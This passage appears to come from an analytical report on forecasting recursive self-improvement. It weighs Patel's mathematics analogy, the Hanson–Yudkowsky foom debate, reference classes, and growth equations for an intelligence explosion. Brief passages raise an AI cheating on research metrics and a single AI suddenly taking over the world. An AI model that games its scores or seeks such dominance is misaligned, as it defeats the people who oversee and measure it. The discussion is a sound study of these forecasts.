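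The facts in the left-hand column are mostly correct, though the one about neurons has exceptions. People have about 86 billion neurons and chimpanzees about 28 billion, but an African elephant has about 250 billion. The readings differ on what caused what, and on whether the same cause operates in AI.

The evolutionary analogy supports a modest conclusion. Evolution, a blind process, got from ape to human intelligence without a vastly bigger brain and without slowing to a halt. This counts against the claim that intelligence must become prohibitively hard to improve somewhere in that range. The fossil record doesn't cover intelligence above the human level, which is the range that matters most in an intelligence explosion.

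### The argument from mathematics

In December 2025 Patel was "moderately bearish" about AI in the short term. He wrote in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that if developers were close to a system that learns as people do, training AI on tasks with checkable outcomes was "doomed". For much of 2026 he still thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November 2026 he expected AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or possibly a couple of months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

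Patel attributes much of the change to mathematics. He says that a model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition in 2024, and could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Early in 2026, AI began solving open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, although some of these may have been open only because nobody had tried them.

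That excuse soon no longer applied. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In the autumn AI took 88 hours to solve the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for each of the seven Millennium Prize problems.

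Patel then argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which AI has excelled. Both contain many well-defined problems, and in both a researcher can get far by trying things persistently and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. Many people had already seen that attention, its central mechanism, was useful for training models in parallel and carrying information across long passages. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks they could have invented the transformer two years earlier. An AI that had read all the relevant papers and never tired might have done so.

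The example is suggestive, but it benefits from hindsight. Someone who knows the answer can pick out the few papers that led to it and ignore the many ideas that looked just as promising in 2015 and came to nothing. The two-year delay could mean that the discovery was easy and people were slow, or that choosing the right combination was the hard part.

Ord objected that AI was starting to automate proof but had shown very little sign of asking powerful questions or opening up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without this ability, and that AI research needs it even less. Mathematicians value a solved conjecture largely for the understanding it brings, so they value the invention of group theory more than an exact count of points one unit apart. An AI company mainly wants a method for training better models, whether or not anyone understands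 why it works. The AI equivalent of working through random conjectures, which is nearly worthless in mathematics, could therefore be very valuable.

This is a strong but limited reply to Ord's objection. It also clarifies how Patel changed his mind. He still thinks AI lacks some of the basic learning abilities that people have, but he no longer thinks it needs them to do AI research.

### Checking a proof and testing an idea

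The most important difference between mathematics and AI research is how hard it is to tell whether an attempt has worked. A computer can check a formal proof quickly and with almost no risk of error, and a correct proof stays correct. Testing a new idea for training AI requires training a model with it. The result may be noisy, and a method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one.

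The cost of checking ideas matters a lot to a researcher whose main strength is persistence, as some invented figures show. Suppose that one idea in a thousand works. Finding it costs about $1,000 if each check costs a dollar, but about $10 million if each check requires a $10,000 training run. Now suppose a small $100 run can weed out 99% of the bad ideas without losing the good one. Screening all thousand ideas costs $100,000, and properly testing the roughly eleven that survive costs another $110,000, for a total of $210,000. With a reliable cheap test, AI research becomes much more like mathematics. Most of the saving disappears if the test often rejects the good idea or passes hundreds of bad ones.

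Persistence also matters less if the researcher is good at guessing what to try. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (Lambert, 2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert predicts that within a few years models will be superhuman at the engineering needed to run programs across many chips. He expects this to make experiments far easier, but not to make the models dramatically different in nature. He thinks good ideas become more valuable as the engineering gets easier. Patel and Lambert agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether a very large number of easy attempts can replace a few good ideas. In an October 2026 test by the research group Epoch AI, two leading models failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one, which is some evidence for Lambert's view.

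Even in mathematics, some advances are hard to check. Patel and Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, discussed how it can take a century to find out whether a new concept was a breakthrough. In an interview with Epoch AI, the mathematician Daniel Litt suggested that AI's mathematical abilities could stay "jagged", meaning very uneven, for a long time. The interview also discussed whether AI could ever solve a Millennium Prize problem, a question that has since been answered. That answer doesn't refute his suggestion, because a system can solve the hardest stated problems and still be poor at deciding which problems to state.

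### Patel's replies

Patel answered his critics eleven days after the essay, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). One reader, who used AI at work every day, had seen nothing like what the essay described. Patel agreed that AI was still worse than people at almost everything. He said that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't do his video editor's job. But he argued that narrow skill at AI research would lead to broad improvement, because the research produces better models. GPT-6 is narrow too, yet it does almost everything far better than GPT-3 did, and he imagined automated research making that much progress in a single year.

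Cindy Wu, another critic, raised the harder problem of defining a score that holds up when an AI looks for ways to cheat. Someone has to do this before anyone can improve the score. Wu thinks turning vague goals into such measures is most of the work of building a generally capable AI.

Patel listed several existing measures, mainly held-out loss, which records how badly a model predicts text kept out of its training. Others are how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game and how many open mathematical problems it can solve. He added that good learning methods tend to work well beyond the tasks they were developed on. The transformer was meant for translation but also proved good at predicting text and generating images. Developers first tested reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, on school mathematics and simple programming.

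To test the part of Wu's objection that concerned data, he had paid for an experiment. With Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, he compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. The computing cost tens of thousands of dollars, perhaps as much as $100,000. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. The data had improved mainly because researchers got better at filtering it and at generating artificial text. AI researchers can do this work without experts in law or medicine, so an automated AI researcher could presumably do it too.

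These replies answer the claim that AI research has no measurable goals, but they do less to answer Wu's point about defining those goals. Held-out loss depends on which text the developers hold out, and a model that gets better at predicting text does not improve equally at every job. The measures are probably good enough to guide a great deal of research on pre-training. It is much less certain that they can guide an AI all the way to the abilities it now lacks, because people have found those abilities the hardest to measure.

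### Evidence still to come

To test Patel's analogy, a company could give AI and a human team the same amount of computing power, let each choose its own experiments, and compare the training methods they develop. If the AI's methods were as good, and still worked in the largest training runs, the analogy would be stronger, because the main difference between mathematics and AI research would matter much less. Data on how well small experiments predict large ones, and on whether those predictions are improving, would also help. The analogy would be weaker if AI kept finding tricks that raise scores on small models but help much less on large ones, or if companies found that their researchers, human or artificial, spent most of their time waiting for chips.

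A list of the problems that OpenAI's systems failed to solve would also be useful. OpenAI has published solutions to many problems, which Patel thinks it did partly to promote its coming models. Without knowing how many other problems the systems attempted, outsiders can't tell how often persistence succeeds, even in mathematics.

Some evidence about AI research doesn't depend on analogy. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent three months inside Anthropic. It concluded that the company was progressing about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as a year earlier, and that most of the acceleration probably came from its use of AI. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence METR found most useful. As such measurements improve, they will matter more than the analogy with mathematics.

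AI in mathematics is a better analogy than human evolution. The systems that solve mathematical problems are the same kind that would do AI research, and developers train them for both by rewarding answers that a computer can check. This shared training method is a known common cause, and natural selection and AI development have none. Researchers can also test its effect by giving a model problems whose solutions are hard to check and measuring how far its performance drops. They can't rerun hominid evolution with selection for engineering. New fossils may change estimates of dates or brain sizes, but they won't show how fast an AI improves when it does its own research.

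Relying on a recent case also has drawbacks. Patel brought his forecast forward by several years within about three months, during a run of spectacular results, and such a run is easy to overrate while it lasts. It is also not yet known whether AI will go on to invent new fields of mathematics or will use up the problems that yield to persistence and then slow down. But Patel's analogy, unlike the one with hominids, can be tested by a specific date. It will have failed if, at the end of 2028, AI is still solving famous problems but has not matched the best human AI researchers.

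## Reference classes and causal explanations

Patel's argument relies on one earlier case, mathematics. Someone who can find several similar cases can instead predict the new case from how those cases turned out, ignoring the new case's details. Psychologists call this the outside view. The inside view predicts from the plan, the obstacles and the steps that should lead to the result. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argue that people too readily treat their problems as unique, and that the inside view makes their forecasts too optimistic.

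### The planning experiments

In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked psychology students to predict when they would hand in their nearly finished theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days and took 55. When asked to assume that everything would go as badly as possible, they predicted an average of 49 days, and fewer than half met even these predictions. When other students thought aloud while predicting, about three-quarters of their thoughts were about the future and 7% were about their own past experience.

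In another experiment, students had one or two weeks to do a computer assignment that took about an hour. Recalling that they usually finished such work about a day before the deadline made almost no difference to their predictions, and they still expected to finish a day sooner than they did. Another group also had to work out what date this habit implied and describe how they might end up finishing then. On average, this group predicted they would finish in 7.0 days, and they took 7.0 days.

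The average bias was gone, but individual predictions were still wrong by about 1.9 days, much the same as in the other groups. These students could use the past to estimate how late people like them tend to be, but not to predict who would be later than usual.

Yudkowsky accepts these results. In *Planning Fallacy*, he advises anyone with a familiar kind of project to ask how long similar ones took and to ignore reasons to expect this one to go faster. He and Hanson disagree about how different from homework a project or event can be before this advice stops working.

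### Hanson's four transitions

Hanson (2008), in *Outside View of Singularity*, applies the outside view to economic history and sees long periods of steady exponential growth separated by rare jumps to a faster rate. He counts perhaps four jumps: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. The growth rates below come from Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) and *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), his article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum.

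| Era | What grew | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | Size of the largest brains | 34 million years | |
| Hunting | Human population | 230,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming | Population and output | 900 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | World output | 15 years | about 60 times |

If the next jump resembles the last two, growth will speed up by a factor of between 60 and 250. The magazine article concludes that the world economy would then double every one to four weeks or so, but dividing a 15-year doubling time by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks and three months. The article's range is closer to a calculation in the 1998 paper, which puts industry's underlying doubling time at about six years.

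The hunting economy doubled about nine times before farming replaced it, and the farming economy about seven times before industry replaced it. The industrial economy has already doubled ten times, so by that record the next jump is overdue. If industry lasts for 16 doublings, as brain growth did, the jump will come around 2075. Hanson suggests the cause could be a machine that can do most human mental work, because labour is the scarcest thing in the economy and machines are cheap to copy.

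The 1998 paper also shows how much these numbers depend on the choice of curve. Hanson fitted the same history in two ways. One fit adds up four exponential curves, including an extra one between farming and modern industry with a doubling time of 58 years. The other uses three curves and lets farming turn into industry gradually. The two match the data almost equally well, with average errors of 1.8% and 1.7%. But the four-curve fit gives a next doubling time of 0.05 to 4 years, while the three-curve fit gives 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message of June 1998, Hanson had given a range of one month to four years, and the abstract of a later version of the paper gives it in days.

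Hanson prefers the three-curve fit, although it did worse in his test. He fitted each model to data up to 1900 and used it to predict how much world output would grow by 2000. The four-curve model predicted 35-fold growth and the three-curve model 22-fold, while actual growth was 37-fold. The three-curve model has overestimated growth since then. Fitted to the full record, it implies that output would double about every 13 years early in this century, but an analysis of economic history by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy puts the latest doubling at 19 years, from 2000 to 2019.

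The early data are also very thin, since the 1998 paper relies on two estimates of the human population for the whole period before 10,000 BC. And the quantity that doubles changes from brain size to people to economic output, so the eras are comparable only if these measure the same underlying thing. The Open Philanthropy analysis finds no need for separate eras and describes one long acceleration, in which the economy has, on average, doubled faster as it has grown.

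Hanson told Yudkowsky in 2008 that he saw a probability of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as before. He also noted that his draft for the magazine had said growth "may" jump again, but the printed version said he expected it to.

Hanson's second conclusion from the transitions mattered more to the debate. The first to adopt a new way of growing seem to have gained less of an advantage over their rivals each time. Britain, for instance, began the Industrial Revolution but did not pull far ahead of the rest of Western Europe. Hanson attributes this partly to people sharing information better and partly to economies depending more on one another. He therefore expects only moderate inequality from the next transition, "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world".

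### Moore's law and the Lucas critique

Yudkowsky's reply borrows from an argument that the economist Robert Lucas made in 1976. While the US Federal Reserve was trying to restrain inflation, economists had observed that unemployment was lower when inflation was higher, a trade-off called the Phillips curve. When the Federal Reserve stopped restraining inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect inflation, and the old relationship shifted. Lucas concluded that economists cannot safely use a regularity to predict a policy's effects if the policy changes the behaviour behind the regularity. They should instead model whatever stays stable when policy changes, such as people's preferences and the available technology.

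Yudkowsky illustrates the same mistake with a conversation he had with the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil had a chart that extended the historical trend of Moore's law, the steady exponential improvement of computer chips, until a $1,000 computer matched one human brain, then a thousand, then a billion. Yudkowsky asked whether it made sense to continue the trend past the point where minds with a billion times our computing power existed. Kurzweil answered that the trend would continue because of such minds. He seemed to suggest that the difficulty of improving chips might rise at the same rate as their designers' abilities.

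Yudkowsky sees no reason why these two rates should match. He argues that the historical trend reflects how fast engineers with human brains solved chip-making problems, so faster engineers should beat it. He imagines minds that run a million times as fast as ours, doing a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and asks whether they would still need a year and a half to design the next generation of chips. He adds that Kurzweil was answering on the spot and may have changed his position since.

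Yudkowsky also states the best objection to his own argument, which is that nobody can measure the "difficulty" of improving a chip the way they can count its transistors, and a different guess about it would give a different forecast. The Lucas critique shows only that a trend may break, not in which direction or by how much. Yudkowsky infers the direction from a further claim, that the speed of human thought was a main cause of the trend. This claim is plausible, but designers also wait for factories and experiments, and faster thinking does not shorten these waits by the same factor.

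Yudkowsky admits that it would be unfair to treat Kurzweil's answer as a model of Hanson's position, and the critique applies less directly to Hanson. Kurzweil extended one curve through a change in its causes, while Hanson predicts a break in the curve from earlier breaks. Hanson's prediction therefore depends on whether the next break will have similar causes. Farming, industry and computers all came from human brains of essentially the same design. That design would also stay the same in Hanson's forecast of fast growth, because he expects the new workers to be copies of human brains running on computers.

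Yudkowsky thinks that faster, larger or better-designed minds would matter far more than additional ones, so he expects Hanson's estimates to be too low. Hanson replied that leaving a factor out of a model does not mean he considers it negligible. This is true, but the forecast is still biased if all the omitted factors push growth the same way.

### Abstraction or analogy

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts from Hanson and Yudkowsky's 2008 argument, which began with a long list of agreements. Both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that long-term trends were suggestive but not strong evidence. They differed most over whether a single AI, written by programmers, would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and estimated that Yudkowsky put it above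 10%.

Hanson's first example was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed that a team should build computer tools, use them to build better tools, and repeat. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team never became radically more productive, even at improving its own tools, and it broke up after Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that good tools need not only a few big insights but also thousands of small ones from a large community. Yudkowsky found the comparison of a mouse to a self-improving AI "flabbergasting".

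Yudkowsky described the dispute as a choice between surface analogies and causal models. Hanson rejected that description, arguing that all reasoning uses abstractions, which keep some details and drop others. We need a hammer's length and the mass of its head to work out how hard it hits, but its colour and texture to decide whether it would look good on a wall. In his view, each abstraction suits its purpose and neither is deeper than the other.

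Hanson prefers to analyze the growth of a broadly capable system with the concepts of growth economics, because thousands of researchers have spent decades applying them to real cases. He thinks new concepts, such as Yudkowsky's "optimization", should first prove useful on familiar problems. It is easy to invent an abstraction that seems to explain the past, and nobody can tell whether it works in a distant and unfamiliar case.

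In *Whence Your Abstractions?*, Yudkowsky replied that the choice of category already contains most of the argument. He wrote that to call both the invention of farming and the arrival of self-improving AI a "singularity" is "very nearly to finish your thesis right there". Hanson had said that how hard a hammer is to carry in a tool kit depends on its volume and mass. Yudkowsky answered that a thin pin ten feet long has little of either but would still be a nuisance to carry. We know this because we can imagine trying to pack it, so we add shape to the list, using causal reasoning to decide which features belong in the category.

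His other example is the death of Socrates. One person predicts that hemlock will kill Socrates because it has killed other people. Another predicts it from what the poison does to the junctions between nerves and muscles, and could do so without having seen a poisoning.

Yudkowsky is right that choosing a class presupposes some view about causes. However, his hemlock example also supports Hanson. The second prediction is trustworthy because chemists have tested their theories on many familiar molecules, and theories of optimization have no comparable record. Hanson's own class has a similar weakness, because it relies on an abstraction that was also new. Economists have tested many ideas about growth, but Hanson wrote in 1998 that he knew of nobody who had formally modelled long-term history as a sequence of exponential eras.

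Yudkowsky distinguishes three situations. When people understand every part of a system, as with a moon rocket, they can calculate an outcome that nobody has seen before. When a case resembles many earlier ones and optimism is common, as with homework, they should use the outside view. When the causes themselves change, he recommends a "weak inside view", which means reasoning about the causes but drawing only loose conclusions, and only when the arguments heavily favor one side. For example, he would say that progress should speed up, but not that its doubling time will halve. Hanson's method therefore gives numbers more precise than the evidence allows. Yudkowsky's method gives only the direction of a change, but governments and companies that want to prepare also need to know its size.

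### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky uses the term "reference class tennis" for exchanges in which one person answers another's reference class with a different one. His example in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010) puts the arrival of self-improving AI in three classes.

| Reference class | Earlier members | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs that a new world is coming | Prophecies such as the apocalypse of Daniel | Nothing happens, since such beliefs have allegedly never come true |
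| Jumps in economic growth | Farming, industry | The whole economy speeds up, and no single AI takes over |
| Changes in how optimisation works | The origin of life, human design | A break so large that expecting business as usual looks foolish |

A commenter proposed the first class, Hanson the second and Yudkowsky the third. Whatever happens, one of them will be able to say afterwards that it obviously belonged to their class. The first class also differs from the others because it contains beliefs rather than events. A long record of failed prophecies is a reason to distrust people who say a new world is coming, but it isn't evidence about how AI research works.

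This problem hardly arises with homework, because a student's past assignments are numerous, probably have much the same causes of delay, and resemble the next assignment as closely as they resemble one another. Yudkowsky took disagreement over the "obvious" reference class as a sign that people were extrapolating too far. He also objected that calling something the outside view can discourage further argument, because anyone who points out how the new case differs then seems to be making excuses. Hanson had warned readers to expect "excuses" for why the next transition would be an exception.

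Hanson answered that he had never tried to end the discussion, and that he had written far more about AI than this one projection. He gave his most persuasive defence of the method in *Foom Debate, Again* (2013), where he calls past transitions a "useful if weak" starting point. He argues that dozens of factors that affect growth have come and gone over the last few million years, but growth has suddenly and lastingly accelerated only three times. An AI's ability to redesign its own mind would, in his view, be one more factor, so it is unlikely to cause an explosion unless there is a specific reason to think it more powerful than the others.

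This requires Yudkowsky to give a reason but doesn't rule one out in advance. His reason is that no factor since the first humans has substantially changed the minds that do the inventing. That is a good reason to expect a large effect, but it doesn't establish that the effect would stay inside one machine.

### When "AI is different" is a fair answer

The opposite mistake is to reject every comparison. One critic of arguments about AI risk complains that believers can dismiss any historical record by saying that superintelligence is different from past technologies. They can also say that a sufficiently intelligent system would find a way round any obstacle, and that present AI systems don't count as evidence because the claim is about later ones. The critic thinks people with the same facts can therefore put a risk at 1% or at 50%, because no observation changes either side's estimate.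 The critic also says that people still disagree about how much the internet contributed to the economy, even with all the records available, so they should be even less confident about a system that doesn't exist.

A reader replied that the history of electricity, television and telephones is a poor guide to whether AI will automate all intellectual work, because the mechanism by which AI could do so is much clearer. This is a fair way to argue that AI is different, because the reader identifies the difference and connects it to the conclusion. The general claim that superintelligence is unlike anything before it includes no specific difference and no such connection.

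A reference class deserves more trust if someone chose its members by a rule before seeing the resulting forecast, and if reasonable changes to the list change the forecast little. Hanson does have a rule, which is to include sudden and lasting increases in growth. But he has only a handful of cases, and his forecast changes from weeks to years when he counts the Industrial Revolution as two steps instead of one.

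People who reject a reference class should say what produced the historical record, give evidence for it, explain how AI changes it and name a result that would prove them wrong. Yudkowsky's argument about Moore's law comes close to meeting this standard. He names the speed of engineers' thinking as a cause, and writes that he would be "downright indignant" if minds a million times faster made slower progress than people. Nobody can run that test yet. A test that could be run sooner is whether research speeds up as AI takes over more of it, and by how much.

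### Scoring the debate

In 2023 a reader searched the 700 pages of the collected debate for incidental predictions that events had since tested. For each one, the reader asked whether the following 15 years would have been more surprising to someone who had believed Hanson or to someone who had believed Yudkowsky. The answer seemed fairly clear for five questions.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Better prediction |
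|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which will come first, AI or copies of human brains? | AI | Probably copies | Yudkowsky, slightly |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No, their designs differ too much | Yes, as designs become standard | Hanson |
| Will an improvement to one system help others? | Rarely | Yes | Hanson |
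| Do algorithms matter more than computing power? | Yes, a 2008 desktop could probably run a human-level mind | No, power and accumulated knowledge matter more | Hanson |

The reader left other questions open, such as how much AI needs human knowledge. Yudkowsky's side is favoured by AlphaGo Zero, a program from 2017 that mastered Go without studying any human games, but language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which favours Hanson. The reader judged that Hanson had done a little better overall, and that his policy of relying on tested concepts had worked well.

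Commenters disputed several of these judgments. Some would have decided the third question in Yudkowsky's favor, because companies mostly train each new model from scratch, and merging two language models usually works only if they share an early stage of training. Another thought Hanson's enthusiasm for Cyc was a much bigger error than one row of the table suggests, because if AI had needed vast amounts of hand-coded knowledge, the success of neural networks should have been impossible. On the last question, a commenter argued that researchers in 2008 would have gained more from today's papers than from today's chips, which may be true but can't be checked.

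The score is therefore fragile, and Yudkowsky would lead if Hanson's third point went to him instead. Hanson's third and fourth points are hardly independent, because both depend largely on AI converging on a single kind of neural network. It is also hard to credit Hanson's method for his successes without blaming it for his failures, such as the guess in his magazine article that copying the brain was the best chance of advanced machine intelligence within a century. The reader complained that it was painful to find any clear predictions at all. Both men would have been easier to judge if they had written down what they expected, by what date and with what probability.

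The events of 2025 and 2026 add evidence on both sides. As Hanson would have expected, AI systems began to do AI research inside large companies with enormous computing power, not in a basement. But as Yudkowsky expected, these systems are models that developers trained, not copies of human brains. Neither man's central prediction has come true. No single AI has gone from near powerlessness to dominance, and the world economy has not begun to double every few weeks or months.

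The clearest new evidence concerns the Lucas critique. As AI took over more of the research at Anthropic, METR found that the company's progress on well-defined tasks sped up, probably mostly because of AI. Yudkowsky predicted a change in this direction, though the finding covers one company over one year, with people still in charge. His disagreement with Hanson about who would gain is still open. It would favour Yudkowsky if AI-assisted research let the leading company pull steadily further ahead of its rivals, and Hanson if the rivals soon made the same gains.

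## Growth models: how the equation decides the outcome

Yudkowsky argued that minds a million times faster than ours should improve computer chips faster than people do, but he declined to say how much faster. Anyone who builds a growth model has to specify how much a given rise in capability adds to the pace of further progress, and then calculates the outcome from that. Most people who model an intelligence explosion agree that AI will help with AI research. Yet progress slows down in some of their models and reaches infinity within a few years in others, usually because they use different equations for how capability affects further progress.

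### What a toy model is for

Economists often feel that they learn something from models whose assumptions they know to be false. *Economic Models as Analogies* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues, 2013) explains this by treating such a model as a "theoretical case", an invented example that people can compare with real ones. One of its illustrations is George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars. Buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, so they offer a price that suits an average car. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, the average car on offer gets worse, and under some assumptions the market collapses completely. Akerlof worked this out for an imaginary market, so a reader who wants to apply it to a real one has to judge how similar the two are.

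Simplicity makes that judgement easier. In Michael Spence's model of education, able workers get degrees because less able workers wouldn't find a degree worth getting, so employers can treat it as a sign of ability. A student who knows the model can work out why a new lawyer in town might take a five-year lease when a six-month lease is available at the same rate, and might even see why a peacock carries a heavy tail. Spence could have made the model more realistic by adding scholarships, different kinds of college and students who enrol out of boredom, but few readers would then have seen its connection to the peacock.

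If a toy model is a kind of analogy, people can test it by asking whether the features that produce its result also exist in the real case. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of this view. A model used this way can't be wrong as long as its mathematics is right, so it makes no testable prediction until someone specifies which real situations it resembles and how closely. Taking the date of an intelligence explosion straight from a toy model skips this step.

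Every model leaves out something important, so an omission alone is no objection. Hanson made much the same point when he told Yudkowsky that he did not consider the factors he had omitted negligible. A useful critic shows that adding a particular factor back would change the answer. Sandberg (2009) recommends using growth models this way in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. Writing a model forces people to show their assumptions, and its predictions may matter less than how the outcome changes when the assumptions do.

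### The power law

The standard model of an intelligence explosion fits on one line:

dA/dt = k × A^r

A is the capability of AI, on a scale the modeller must choose, and dA/dt is how fast it is rising. The constant k sets the overall speed and is unrelated to the k of the atomic pile. The power r determines how strongly the pace depends on the current level of capability. It is the elasticity of the pace with respect to capability, and it is constant in this model.

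The outcome depends on how long each doubling takes. Growing from 1 to 2 means adding 1, and growing from 2 to 4 means adding 2, so the second doubling requires twice as much growth. The pace has also risen by a factor of 2^r, so each doubling takes 2 ÷ 2^r times as long as the one before. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is exactly 1, they all take the same time. If r is above 1, each takes a fixed fraction of the time of the last, so infinitely many doublings take a finite amount of time. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

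| Power r | Each doubling takes | Time to grow 1,024-fold | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | twice as long as the last | 1,023 years | linear growth |
| 0.5 | 41% longer than the last | 75 years | faster than linear, slower than exponential |
| 1 | the same time | 10 years | exponential growth |
| 1.5 | 29% less time than the last | 3.3 years | infinite after 3.4 years |
| 2 | half as long as the last | just under 2 years | infinite after 2 years |

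The roboticist Hans Moravec was surprised to find that setting the power to 2 made growth infinite at a finite date. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003), he showed that any power above 1 does the same. As the power approaches 1, that date moves further into the future but remains finite. With a power of 1.01 and a first doubling of one year, it is about 145 years away. Before then, the path can look like ordinary exponential growth. A 1,024-fold increase takes 9.7 years, compared with 10 years for a true exponential, and no existing measure of AI capability is precise enough to detect the difference.

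### Jones's equation with AI as the labour

The power law gives no reason for r to have one value rather than another. Many recent modellers take theirs from an equation for the production of ideas that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their basic productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers getting in one another's way, so that twice as many people produce less than twice as much. The exponent β, which is above 0, allows for ideas getting harder to find.

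If the number of researchers stays the same, this is the power law with r = 1−β, which is below 1, so progress slows. Steady exponential progress requires a growing workforce. For example, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.9, technology can improve by 2% a year only if the number of researchers grows by 3% a year. Jones suggested that technology itself had made this possible by allowing the population to grow.

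AI could supply the extra researchers much faster. Suppose that AI systems do all the research and that A measures how efficiently they use computing power. The amount of research labour is then the computing power C multiplied by A, because the same computers can run twice as many AI workers when the efficiency doubles. Putting C × A in place of L gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

With C held fixed, this is the power law again, with r = 1+λ−β. Growth slows if λ is smaller than β, is exponential if they are equal, and becomes singular if λ is larger. Two examples with invented numbers illustrate this. In both, λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes a year.

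| | β = 0.9 | β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from a doubled AI workforce | 1.52 times | 1.52 times |
| Added difficulty after a doubling of efficiency | 1.87 times | 1.23 times |
| Time for the next doubling | 23% longer | 19% shorter |
| Power r | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Time to grow 1,024-fold | 30 years | 4.7 years |
| Long run | ever slower | infinite after 5.3 years |

In both columns, ideas get harder to find and extra workers bring diminishing returns. In a mailing-list message, *Re: Hans Moravec*, Hanson (1999) explained why this doesn't rule out acceleration. Economists usually assume diminishing returns to each factor of production but allow for increasing returns to all of them together. If output depends on two factors, each with an exponent of 0.6, doubling either one raises output by 52%, while doubling both raises it by 130%. Hanson wrote that when the economy changes in some fundamental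 way, the key question is whether the newly changing factor is enough to tip the balance.

Replacing L with C × A makes several easily missed assumptions. It leaves out human researchers, treats every gain in efficiency as an equal gain in research labour, and gives no separate role to the computing power that experiments need. Cunningham and colleagues make these assumptions explicit by drawing the model as a network. They multiply the elasticities along each feedback loop and add the results. Suppose that a 1% rise in efficiency directly raises the pace of improvement by 0.4%. It also raises the capability of AI systems by 0.9%, and each 1% of capability raises the pace by a further 0.8%. The total is 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.12, which is above 1, so progress accelerates. If a shortage of computers for experiments later cuts the last figure from 0.8 to 0.5, the total falls to 0.85 and the acceleration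 ends. The exponents in Jones's equation are usually constants, so his model cannot produce a temporary acceleration of this kind.

Readers who compare models should also check what r stands for. Ord uses it for the power of A, as here. Sandberg calls that power φ and uses r for a growth rate in a different equation. In estimates of the returns to software research, r often means the ratio λ ÷ β. This ratio is easy to confuse with the power 1+λ−β because both pass 1 when λ equals β. In the right-hand column of the table, the ratio is 2 and the power is 1.3. Someone who mistook the ratio for the power would expect each doubling to take half as long as the last, but it would take only 19% less time.

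### Faster than exponential but never infinite

In the power law, growth faster than every exponential always reaches infinity in finite time, which is called a singularity. In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, the economists Trammell and Korinek call super-exponential growth without a singularity a "Type I" growth explosion and growth with a singularity a "Type II" explosion. Ord shows that an equation only slightly different from the power law can produce a Type I explosion.

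In the equation dA/dt = A × log(A), the growth rate of capability A is proportional to its logarithm, which rises by the same amount with every doubling. If the first doubling takes a year, later ones take roughly half a year, a third, a quarter and so on. The sum of these times has no limit, so capability never reaches infinity. Growth is still fast, with more than 12,000 doublings in the first ten years. If the logarithm is squared, the doublings take about a year, a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on. These times add up to less than 20 months, so capability reaches infinity within that period. Moravec had found the same boundary between growth that reaches infinity in finite time and growth that does not in 2003, while trying functions that grow "a smidge" faster than a straight line.

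Ord suggests how the logarithm might arise. Suppose each of A AI researchers becomes somewhat more productive as their number grows, because they learn from one another. If this benefit grows with the logarithm of their number, total progress is proportional to A × log(A). But if ideas also get even slightly harder to find in the way Jones assumed, growth falls back below exponential, so Ord regards this first result as little more than an interesting footnote. The possibility matters much more when progress comes in steps.

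### Progress in steps

All the equations so far treat progress as continuous, as if each tiny gain immediately helped to produce the next, but real feedback takes time. In Ord's example, a microphone stands 30 metres from the loudspeaker it feeds. The howl grows in jumps about a tenth of a second apart, because the sound takes that long to travel back. These gaps are too short to notice, so a continuous equation works well. But in AI development a step can last for months, because a new system can't do research until someone has trained it.

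In the power law with r at 2, if capability and k both start at 1 and time is in years, the continuous version reaches infinite capability after one year. If a company instead releases one system a year, and each release adds the square of the current capability, capability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and is above three million after five years. This growth eventually outgrows any exponential, but capability is finite on every date because only a finite number of releases have happened by then and each one added a finite amount.

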